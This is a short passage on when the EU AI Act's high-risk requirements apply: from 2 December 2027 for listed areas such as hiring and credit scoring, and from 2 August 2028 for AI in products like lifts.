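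The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the electricity supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.
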